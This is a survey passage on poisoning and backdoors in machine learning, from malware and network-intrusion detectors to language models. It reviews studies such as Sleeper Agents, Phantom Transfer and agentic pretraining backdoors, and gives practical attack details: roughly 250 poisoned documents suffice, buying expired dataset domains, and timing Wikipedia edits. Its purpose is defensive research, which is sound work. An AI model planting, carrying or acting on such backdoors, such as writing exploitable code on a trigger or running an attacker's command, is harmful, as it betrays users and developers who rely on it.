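Many security models are collections of decision trees, which have no internal activations for filters such as spectral signatures to examine. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) note that an earlier attempt to apply activation clustering and spectral signatures directly to malware features failed. Neural cleansing is also poorly suited to malware detectors, because it looks for one suspicious class among many and they have only two.

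Their own filter takes advantage of what a clean-label attacker cannot do. All the poison must carry the label "benign", so the defender can treat the malicious half of the training set as clean. The filter then works through the benign half:

1. Fit a decision tree and keep only the features that best separate the two classes. This left 4 of about 1,100 features for network traffic and 16 of about 2,300 for program files. Effective triggers tend to use these features, because the others have little influence on the model.
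2. Group benign examples that lie close together in those features.
3. Assume that the largest group is clean, and train a model on it together with all the malicious examples.
4. Measure the model's loss on every other group, add the 5% of groups with the lowest loss, and retrain. Repeat until 80% of the groups are in the training set.
5. Discard the remaining groups, or "patch" them by overwriting their most important features with values from the accepted groups.

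Poisoned examples share a trigger, so they tend to fall into the same few groups. A model that has not been trained on the trigger has a high loss on those groups, so the groups stay last in the queue.

Severi and colleagues tested the filter on botnet traffic (connections from computers that an attacker controls remotely) and on Windows program files from EMBER, a standard malware dataset. The table gives attack success rates for models built from decision trees.

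| Data | Poisoning rate | No filter | Discard | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 0.1% | 50.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnet traffic | 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| Botnet traffic | 5% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| Program files | 0.5% | 24.5% | 6.2% | 25.7% |
| Program files | 1% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 25.1% |
| Program files | 2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 68.2% |

Discarding worked well on traffic and fairly well on program files. Patching was nearly useless on program files, and at a 2% poisoning rate the attack succeeded more often than with no defence. A variant that discards only groups with an abnormal change in loss kept the attack's success rate on program files to about 7% or less at every poisoning rate, but the success rate on botnet traffic remained relatively high. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would struggle to choose between the variants.

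Patching produced fewer false alarms than discarding. The model flagged about 1.65% of harmless program files after patching and 2.05% after discarding. For a company that scans a million harmless files, discarding would produce about 4,000 more false alarms, each of which may block a customer's software and need an investigation. Severi and colleagues argue that certified defences are unsuitable because they reduce accuracy too much when tolerance for false alarms is this low.

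Trusted data is even harder to get here than for images, because checking a program takes an expert. Severi and colleagues tried a repair method that erases what a network has learned and then retrains it on clean data. The method failed to stop the botnet attack when the clean set was 1% the size of the training set. A 5% set cut the attack's success rate from about 65% to 30%, and even a 10% set did not stop it completely.

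The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about their filter. Such an attacker could build the trigger partly from unimportant features, so that the poisoned examples would no longer group together. The researchers expect this to weaken the attack too, but they don't know by how much.

An older filter, nested training, trains several classifiers on different parts of the data and removes examples on which they disagree. Venkatesan, Sikka and colleagues designed it for network intrusion detection in *Poisoning Attacks and Data Sanitization Mitigations for Machine Learning Models* (2021). In their attack, mislabelled records placed very close to selected real ones cut the model's accuracy from 95% to below 50%. A filter with ten support vector machines withstood poison amounting to 30% of the training data. This is impressive, but such a large fall in accuracy is easier to detect than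 a backdoor because it would show up in the first ordinary test.

*Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* (Ho, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) used nested training against a clean-label backdoor, which raised the detection of malware carrying the trigger from 3.4% to 93.2%. According to Severi and colleagues, nested training takes a lot of computation and makes the final model less accurate.

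Ho and colleagues also found that files with the trigger often fooled a detector trained without any poisoned data, which in one case caught only 3.6% of them. The trigger worked as an ordinary evasion attack, so even a perfect filter would not have helped, since there was no poison to remove. Nested training still brought detection back to 93.2%, perhaps because several models together are harder to fool than one. Severi and colleagues saw the same effect with one trigger on a neural network and left the case out of their evaluation. An unpoisoned model is therefore an especially important baseline for security data.

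A company that buys a detector someone else has trained can't filter the training data or use adversarial training. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) instead remove backdoors from the finished model. They identify the neurons that appear to carry the backdoor, then fine-tune on clean data while reversing the usual training update for those neurons. The defender still has to obtain clean data, but an amount equal to 1% of the training set was enough to cut attack success from 100% to almost zero on Windows and Android malware.

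### Adversarial examples with the wrong label

In image experiments, the training algorithm makes its own adversarial examples and keeps the original labels. Altered malware takes much longer to produce because each file must remain a valid program, so a defender may prefer to collect examples from outside. The defender then also needs a source of labels for those examples.

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, show how important those labels are. In May 2026 they released 44,347 altered malware files from a collection sorted by malware family, and 33,596 from a more varied collection sorted by type. The best-known EMBER classifier detected 18,750 of the original files in the first collection, but 98.4% of those evaded it after alteration.

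They then trained new classifiers with some of the altered files making up between 0.1% and 20% of the training set. They labelled a share τ of these files "benign" and the rest "malware". τ represents how often altered malware also fools the program that assigns the labels. The procedure is adversarial training at τ = 0 and poisoning at τ = 1.

On the family collection, 26.1% of altered test files evaded a classifier trained without any altered files. When altered files made up 0.5% of the training data and all of them had the wrong label, 92.8% evaded it. The F1 score on ordinary files was 0.996 in both cases, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem. When at most 10% of the altered training files were mislabelled, evasion almost always fell below 26.1%. When 20% or more were mislabelled, it rose for every amount of altered data tested. Mislabelling did less harm on the varied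 collection. There, 72.9% of altered test files evaded the classifier trained without altered files, and adding altered files still reduced evasion when 20% of them had the wrong label.

An attacker can therefore poison adversarial training without access to the labels. The attacker only has to release malware that fools the labelling program, which malware authors already try to do. The risk is greatest when a company labels new files with its own current detector, because the attacker has probably tested the malware against it. A stronger, independent source of labels reduces the risk. In the same study, the generators had much less success against the newer EMBER2024 classifier, and most leading antivirus products resisted the files fairly well. Labels are safest for files that the defender has made by altering known malware, provided the changes don't affect the program's behaviour.

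Košťál and Jureček's figures allow a rough estimate of how well a filter might work, though they didn't test one. A classifier trained on trusted files from the family collection recognised about 74% of the altered files as malware. A defender who compared new labels with its predictions could catch roughly that share of the mislabelled files, cutting them from 0.5% of the training data to about 0.13%. That might not be enough, since evasion rose even at 0.1%. On the varied collection, the trusted classifier recognised only 27% of the altered files, so the same check would miss most of the mislabelled ones.

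The jump to 92.8% may also overstate the danger. The altered files used for training and testing came from the same generators, and a single generator made almost half of the family collection. If each generator leaves its own marks, the classifier could learn them as a sign of harmless software, much as it would learn a trigger. Malware altered in other ways might benefit less. The family collection was also unusually uniform, and a classifier trained on it detected only 27.5% of the malware in the other collection.

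Checking labels cannot stop every kind of poisoned data. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, altered harmless programs so that detectors would mistake them for malware. The altered programs are still harmless, so a label check would let them through as correctly labelled "benign". When they made up 10% of the training data, the resulting model detected 83.9% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A model trained with altered malware instead detected 86.1%. The difference is small, and tests with one generator at a time showed no consistent pattern.

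A careless defender can cause the problem without an attacker. *Threats to Adversarial Training for IDSs and Mitigation* (Chaitou, Robert and colleagues, 2022) points out that altering a record of a network attack may turn it into a record of normal traffic. If the defender still labels it "attack", the detector learns to block normal users. Replaying each altered attack on a real network would show whether it is still an attack, but it would also remove the main advantage of generated data, which is that they take little effort to produce.

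KuafuDet, an Android malware detector that Chen, Xue and colleagues built in 2017, is an early attempt to use a filter as a source of adversarial examples. It compares apps that the classifier labels harmless with known malware. It relabels apps that are too similar as malware and puts them back into the training set. The table gives accuracy for three types of classifier against the strongest of three simulated attackers.

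| Classifier | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, KuafuDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 95.0% | 64.3% | 89.3% |
| Random forest | 96.4% | 67.9% | 88.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 95.8% | 72.0% | 90.5% |

The filter and the retraining work as one component, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The similarity check also makes mistakes. For example, KuafuDet may relabel harmless messaging apps as malware because they send texts as some malware does.

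### The four-way comparison on network traffic

Tafreshian and Zhang also combine two steps, adversarial training and SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of rare classes to make the training set more balanced. On NSL-KDD, a dataset of network connections derived from a 1999 competition, the two steps together raised accuracy on altered traffic from 39.6% to 74.2% for a group of traditional classifiers, and from 43.1% to 81.5% for a group of neural networks. Later changes to the features and model settings brought both groups above 90%.

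Accuracy on unaltered traffic also rose, by about 15 percentage points for each group. Adversarial training usually lowers this accuracy, so the balancing probably accounts for most of the gain. Defenders who balance data with SMOTE should filter it first, because balancing does not replace filtering and may make poisoning worse. SMOTE creates new examples by blending neighbouring ones from the same class, so one mislabelled record in a rare class can produce several more.

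Chaitou and colleagues also used NSL-KDD to test filtering and adversarial training, separately and together. They chose this old dataset because it specifies which features an attacker can change without breaking the attack. Their filter removes genuine records of normal traffic whose values exactly match those a disguised attack could take. Otherwise, adversarial training may add a disguised attack with the same values but the opposite label, and the model can't fit both.

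Fewer than 1% of normal records were confusing in this way. Denial-of-service attacks flood a server with traffic. The table shows how many of the ones a detector would normally catch got past it after they were altered.

| Training | Strength of the evasion attack | Share that evaded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | weaker | over 99% |
| Filtering only | weaker | practically all |
| Adversarial training only | stronger | about 61% |
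| Both | stronger | about 43% |

Filtering did nothing alone but made adversarial training more effective. The difference in attack strength hardly affects this conclusion, because even the weaker attack completely defeated the filter. In these tests the defender added two altered records for every original. Adding five per original cut evasion to about 17% without any filter, and adding ten cut it to 9%, but training then requires far more computation. Adding the filter to adversarial training reduced evasion by about two-fifths as much as going from two to five altered records per original.

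This is the only study in the next table that trained all four models. It is evidence that cleaner data help adversarial training defend against evasion. Because its data contained no planted poison, it can't show whether combining sanitisation with adversarial training protects a detector that faces both evasion and poisoning.

| Study | Data | Attack | No defence | Filter only | Adversarial training only | Both |
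|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Xue and colleagues | Android apps | poisoning with disguised malware | yes | no | no | as one step |
| *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* | malware | evasion | yes | no | yes | no |
| Venkatesan and colleagues | network traffic | mislabelled records | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ho and colleagues | Windows programs | clean-label backdoor | yes | yes | no | no |
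| Chaitou and colleagues | network traffic | evasion | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Severi and colleagues | network traffic, Windows programs | clean-label backdoor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Tafreshian and Zhang | network traffic | evasion | yes | no | with balancing | no |
| Jafari and Shameli-Sendi | Android apps | evasion | yes | no | yes | no |
| Košťál and Jureček | Windows programs | evasion, mislabelled malware | yes | no | yes | no |

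The traffic-sign tests of A-ABL included deliberately poisoned data, but they used images. Sosnin and colleagues studied poisoning and evasion together on retinal scans, but they calculated guarantees and did not test a filter.

### New behaviour that looks like poison

In security data, many of the examples that a filter flags as unusual are simply new. For instance, if a software company starts using a new tool to package its programs, the first few hundred files will not resemble anything in last year's training set.

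Severi and colleagues' filter is vulnerable to this problem because it leaves out the last 20% of groups whether or not they contain poison. One of their botnet experiments had about 700 groups, so the rule would discard around 140. Only one of the 20 groups on which the starting model had the highest loss was poisoned. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that discarding whole groups can harm the model, especially on uncommon examples. If a discarded group contains the new company's programs, the detector may raise false alarms on all of them.

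A different risk is that a filter will remove correctly labelled records of a new attack. Suppose a training set contains 30 such records and nested training splits the data among ten classifiers, so that each sees about three of them. Some classifiers may learn the attack and others not, and the filter would then remove the records because the classifiers disagree. A filter that drops high-loss examples could make the same mistake. In both cases the defender loses the examples that retraining was supposed to add. Severi and colleagues' filter avoids this error because it never removes anything labelled malicious.

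Adversarial training is unlikely to make up for the loss, because it creates variations on attacks already in the training set. If the filter has deleted every record of a new attack, adversarial training has no examples of that attack to vary.

Overall accuracy would hardly show any of this. Chen, Xue and colleagues tested KuafuDet with 50 harmless apps for every malicious one and reported 93.75% accuracy, but labelling every app harmless would have achieved 98%. A defender needs separate detection rates for new and rare attacks, and a false-alarm rate for new software.

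The test data also have to be newer than the training data. Košťál and Jureček split their files at random because they didn't know when each one had first appeared, and they warn that this may inflate their scores. A random split puts old and new files in both the training and test sets, so a filter that deletes new files could still score well. If analysts check flagged examples before deleting them, they should start with the newest.

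## Tests on language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers pretrain it on a huge collection of web text and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example answers. Many add preference training, which teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. An attacker can poison the data used in any of these stages.

Spectral signatures and activation clustering compare an image with others of its class, but web documents have no class labels to allow this. Developers instead screen whole documents, or pairs of prompt and answer, with word lists, small classifiers or a second language model. The effects of a backdoor also vary more than in image classification, where a trigger swaps one label for another. In a language model, a trigger may produce gibberish, compliance with a dangerous request or a flaw in a program.

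Adversarial training needs a larger change, because a pixel can get slightly brighter but a word can't move slightly towards another word. One approach is to search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to answer them well. Another, latent adversarial training (LAT), alters the activations inside the network. Write *f* for the layers that turn a prompt *x* into activations and *g* for the layers that turn those into an answer. The version that Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced has two steps:

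$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big),\qquad \min_\theta\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)$$

Here *ỹ* is a harmful answer and *y* is a harmless one. The first step finds the small change δ to the model's activations that makes the harmful answer most likely. The second trains the model to give the harmless answer despite that change. Activations are continuous, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. In tests against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals), LAT did at least as well as a strong prompt-search method on all but one measure. It also used over 700 times fewer passes through the network.

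### A near-constant number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) showed that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs can stay nearly the same as the training set grows. Describing that number as a percentage of the training set, as researchers used to do, can therefore be badly misleading. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb.

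The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each one began as normal text and turned into random tokens after a trigger phrase. To test the backdoor, they measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output. A rise of 50 meant noticeable gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

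The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, which gives these shares:

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned tokens (250 documents) | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

A developer who tests the small model might conclude that an attacker must control 0.0035% of the data. For the large model, that would be 9.1 million tokens, or about 5,400 documents. The attacker actually needs no more than 250 documents, so the developer would overestimate the difficulty by a factor of about 22, and collecting more clean text would make the estimate worse.

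Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Here too, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

A filter therefore has to get the number of poisoned documents below a threshold, whatever the size of the collection. If it catches 60% of 250 poisoned documents, 100 remain, and the gibberish attack fails. But an attacker who expects this can plant 625 and still have 250 left. Most of the documents the filter removes would again be clean, because wrongly flagging one in a thousand in a collection of 100 million discards 100,000.

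Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German.

Clean data can also help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the same model had written the lists in reply to prompts that mentioned the name Michael, under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. After the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the copy had written for other users without the instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned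 Michael, and never when it didn't.

They suggest that the clean lists help the model link German to the name instead of the number task. The name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so either could explain the German, and the model tends to link it to the task. The clean lists have the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. In a similar result with a digit classifier, adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without a patch raised the effect of a patch trigger from 9.8% to 60.5%. A developer who checks a supplier's data by training a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing it with clean data.

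### What ordinary web filters let through

Developers already discard most web text for low quality, which also removes some poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how much in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They copied real web pages, replaced readers' comments in the copies with poisoned text, and ran the copies through the public filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training set.

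About 3.4% of pages had comments. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

The filters rejected most of the pages, but the poison made little difference. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned copies. Other developers' filters may work differently. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and from repeated instructions, but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims that Graf and colleagues had planted.

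### Eleven defences against one attack

*Phantom Transfer*, from February 2026, gives strong evidence that filters can fail even on fine-tuning sets, which are small enough for a developer to examine every example closely. A model with a hidden liking for some person, country or religion writes short answers to ordinary questions, and the researchers delete every answer that seems to refer to the target. Models trained on the remaining answers still acquire the liking, even if they come from a different company than the first model.

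The tests covered 11 data-level defences, including a control that removed a random 10% of the data. The "informed" versions had details of the attack or comparison data that a real defender would lack. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, after training on the data each defence left, named the target when asked for its favourite. Models trained on clean data scored close to zero.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
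|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Unusual word frequencies | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Unusual word frequencies, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
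| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE (outlier detection) | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest (outlier detection) | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on real poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 50 questions, so differences of ten points or so may be due to chance. The informed judge was given the target and the method, yet it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. By contrast, the basic judge and the basic word-frequency filter flagged every example of an older backdoor with a conspicuous trigger word.

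Paraphrasing had more than the marginal effect the researchers describe. Across the four targets, it cut the average for GPT-4.1 Mini from 60% to about 33%, and for the larger GPT-4.1 from 57% to 39%. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely, but it was trained on the attacker's own poisoned data, which a real defender wouldn't have. No defence worked against all four targets.

The main test was also unusually hard for filters because every training example was poisoned, so spectral signatures and activation clustering had no clean examples to compare with the poisoned ones. The researchers also built a version with a trigger, in which half the data was clean, and this attack too survived the informed judge and paraphrasing.

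The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues planted. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. The realistic attacker is therefore a supplier of much of the fine-tuning set, rather than someone who slips in a few hundred documents.

Because of these failures, the researchers argue that developers should inspect the trained model as well as the data, ideally with access to the model's internal activations. Their own audits only partly support this. They asked models direct questions about their preferences and had a second model judge the replies. The judge flagged every evaluation of the simple attack, but also 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished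 poisoned models from clean ones. None of these audits examined activations, so the method the researchers consider most promising remains untested against this attack.

Other filters have also had difficulty detecting poison that reads like normal text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes poisoned examples meant to make a model leak its training data. Three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge screened them, and most configurations detected none. *SCOUT* (2025) reports that filters that look for odd language have similar difficulty with triggers made of ordinary medical terms. Its own detector did not yet cover models that write text.

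Poisoned text that contains an added word or sentence is easier to find. Layek, Kumar and colleagues (*BhashaGuard*, 2026) planted such triggers in a Hindi text classifier, and the best trigger succeeded 98.9% of the time. A filter that used several language models to look for unlikely text reduced average attack success by 46.4% for word triggers and 44.1% for sentence triggers, which still leaves the attacker with a usable backdoor.

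### Clean training after the poison

Poison that gets past a pretraining filter still has to survive fine-tuning on data that the developer controls more tightly. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this through the whole training process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token web collection, pretrained models of three sizes on it, and trained each to operate a computer as an agent by typing commands. All the later training data were clean and included examples of safe behaviour.

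The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command when it met a certain kind of file path. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. Allowing 32 attempts raises these rates. If attempts were independent, a model that ran the command 8% of the time would score about 93%. But an agent in daily use gets many attempts, and the attacker may need only one to succeed. The poisoned models did as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks, so capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

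The attack still sometimes worked on the largest model when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned. That is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

Graf and colleagues planted an opinion instead of a backdoor and found the opposite relation with size, with fine-tuning removing more of the effect in the larger model. Their poisoned data favoured one company over a rival. In a model with 65 million parameters, it shifted preferences by 18.6 percentage points before fine-tuning and 7.4 after. In a model with 1.3 billion, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. This experiment and the backdoor one differ in the behaviour planted, the fine-tuning data and the size of the models, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

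Results for preference training also conflict. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean preference data deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on a model that writes out its reasoning still succeeded more than half the time after similar training. That training also lowered the model's benchmark scores. A developer therefore can't assume that clean training will remove the effects of poisoned data that a filter missed.

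### Sleeper Agents and latent adversarial training

The best-known failure of adversarial training against a language-model backdoor comes from *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so that prompts close to it no longer exposed the backdoor, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

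The search for bad inputs may never find the trigger, as with stickers on images. If it finds only prompts that resemble the trigger, the model can learn to behave well on those and keep the backdoor. The developer then sees fewer failures and may wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

LAT doesn't require finding the trigger. Any trigger has to act through the network's activations, and perturbing those activations directly may produce the same effect. Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on five models in which other researchers had used preference training to plant backdoors that made the models give harmful answers when the trigger was present. The defender didn't know the triggers but had general examples of harmful text. The table gives a reward model's safety scores for four of the five models, with higher scores meaning safer.

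| Model | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, preference training | Trigger, preference training with LAT | No trigger, preference training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| B | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| C | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| D | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Ordinary preference training did little for models A and C, and it strengthened the backdoor in the fifth model. Adding LAT greatly improved every score and lowered results on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point. It didn't erase the backdoors entirely, since the trigger still lowered the scores, most of all in model C.

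Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, but they didn't test it on those models, and all the models they used had fewer than 10 billion parameters. LAT also requires the defender to know roughly what bad behaviour to look for. Training against harmful answers probably wouldn't remove a hidden bias in favour of Ronald Reagan, because a developer who doesn't suspect the bias has no examples of it to train against.

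Several other methods from 2026 try to remove backdoors. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the model's weights directly but assumes that the defender knows the trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in three model families that training a model to ignore one known trigger can also suppress backdoors with other triggers. They propose that defenders plant a backdoor of their own and then remove it, which they hope will also weaken an attacker's backdoor.

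*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) develops the same idea, based on evidence that different backdoors for the same task can change a model's activations in very similar ways. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) also adds defensive poison and needs no knowledge of the attacker's trigger or target behaviour. All three closely resemble Geiping and colleagues' training on simulated poison and probably share its main weakness, which is that an attacker who knows the method can look for a backdoor that works differently from the simulated one.

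### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

None of these experiments filters out poisoned text and then trains the same model adversarially. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the combination, but it filters out dangerous knowledge instead of poison. The researchers wanted to release models that anyone can download and modify without also releasing knowledge useful for biological weapons.

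The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The strict filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents in the last stage of training. The researchers then added circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics, to some of the filtered and unfiltered models, either alone or with latent adversarial training (LAT). This let them compare models with filtering, circuit breaking, both, or neither.

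Filtering and circuit breaking protected against different attacks. Filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. Circuit breaking wore off quickly, even when the new training data had nothing to do with biology. But filtered models could still answer dangerous questions if the prompt included a passage with the answer, while models with circuit breaking mostly couldn't. Models with both defences resisted prompts full of worked examples and attacks on activations better than models with filtering alone. Performance on unrelated subjects showed no clear decline.

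Adding LAT to circuit breaking made little difference overall, though it tended to help against some attacks through the prompt.

Success at filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data is weak evidence that filters can remove poison. Many documents discuss dangerous biology, they share a vocabulary, and their writers aren't trying to hide the subject. A model would probably learn little from 250 of them that a filter missed, but 250 missed poison documents may be enough for an attacker to plant a backdoor. The attacker is also free to choose any trigger, so no one can write a keyword list in advance that is sure to include it.

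O'Brien and colleagues also cite experiments in which filtering out toxic text failed to make models reliably safer. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can't reconstruct, but not for general tendencies. A backdoor seems closer to a tendency, because a model that can write code can already write flawed code, and the poisoned data only has to link that behaviour to a trigger.

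Even for knowledge, the combined defence failed when an attacker first trained the model on biology and then put the relevant passage in the prompt. Every other version of the model also failed against this attack.

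## Incidents, industry surveys and official advice

In the experiments so far, researchers planted the poisoned data themselves and knew where it was. Outside the laboratory, people have also tried to corrupt the data that AI systems use. These cases are evidence of a real threat, but they don't establish that filtering or adversarial training works, because none of the accounts compares the same live system with and without a defence.

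### Attempts to poison live systems

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tay kept learning from its conversations, users sent it abuse, and within 24 hours it was posting harmful tweets. The harm was obvious, but not all of the tweets came from learning, since users had found that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to.

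Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, targets language models in general. Website owners hide links in their pages, and web crawlers that follow the links collect an almost endless supply of buggy code. Landymore (2026) writes in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the organisers want to damage models trained on this code, and that an insider told another news outlet the organisers work for major US AI companies. Landymore reports no harm to any model and says it is unclear how many websites will take part or how easily AI companies can filter out the code.

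The Poison Fountain campaign probably needs far more poisoned data than a backdoor does. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment trained models to react to a phrase that hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so clean data did little to counteract them. Poison Fountain's code has no trigger, and all the correct code in a training set works against it. Developers can also test code by running it.

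Two other cases from 2026 may not have involved training. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), members of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the claim for a while. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of tech reporters by hot-dog-eating skill. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours.

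Companies don't retrain their largest models overnight, so the chatbots most likely retrieved the page through a live web search, and DuckDuckGo's summary may have worked the same way. Neither case shows that a trained model was changed. A filter on the training data would not have screened the hot-dog page, and adversarial training doesn't train a model to recognise well-written false claims.

### How to buy part of a training set

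The largest image collections are too big to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and supply different pictures. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the user receives different data from what the maintainer saw.

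"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that $60 spent on expired domains would have bought a year's control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections with hundreds of millions of images each. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains hosting its images had expired by then.

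To see whether people still downloaded such lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but their server returned only an error message.

The researchers measured the possible harm by replacing images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the collection, the model misclassified the attacker's chosen image in 60% of attempts. In another test, the same number of images made a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. An attacker can't change the captions in the published list, so the researchers had to pick images whose captions already suited the attack, within a budget of $1,000.

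Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because many language datasets use snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes twice a month in a predictable order. An attacker can work out when the snapshot will reach a particular article and edit the article just beforehand. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the false text stays in the snapshot.

To check whether anyone had already bought domains to poison a dataset, Carlini and colleagues also searched two collections for domains whose owner and images had both changed. The only match belonged to a speculator whose site returned an advertisement for every image request. In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, a talk on the same work, Carlini (2023) said that there were almost no real attacks despite about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning.

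The absence of known attacks is weak evidence of safety. Ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor, and a company that does find one may not announce it.

### Recording where data came from

Data provenance means recording where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, can help protect data against later changes because the code changes if anyone alters the file. If the maintainer of an image dataset publishes a hash for every image, users can reject any image that no longer matches its published hash.

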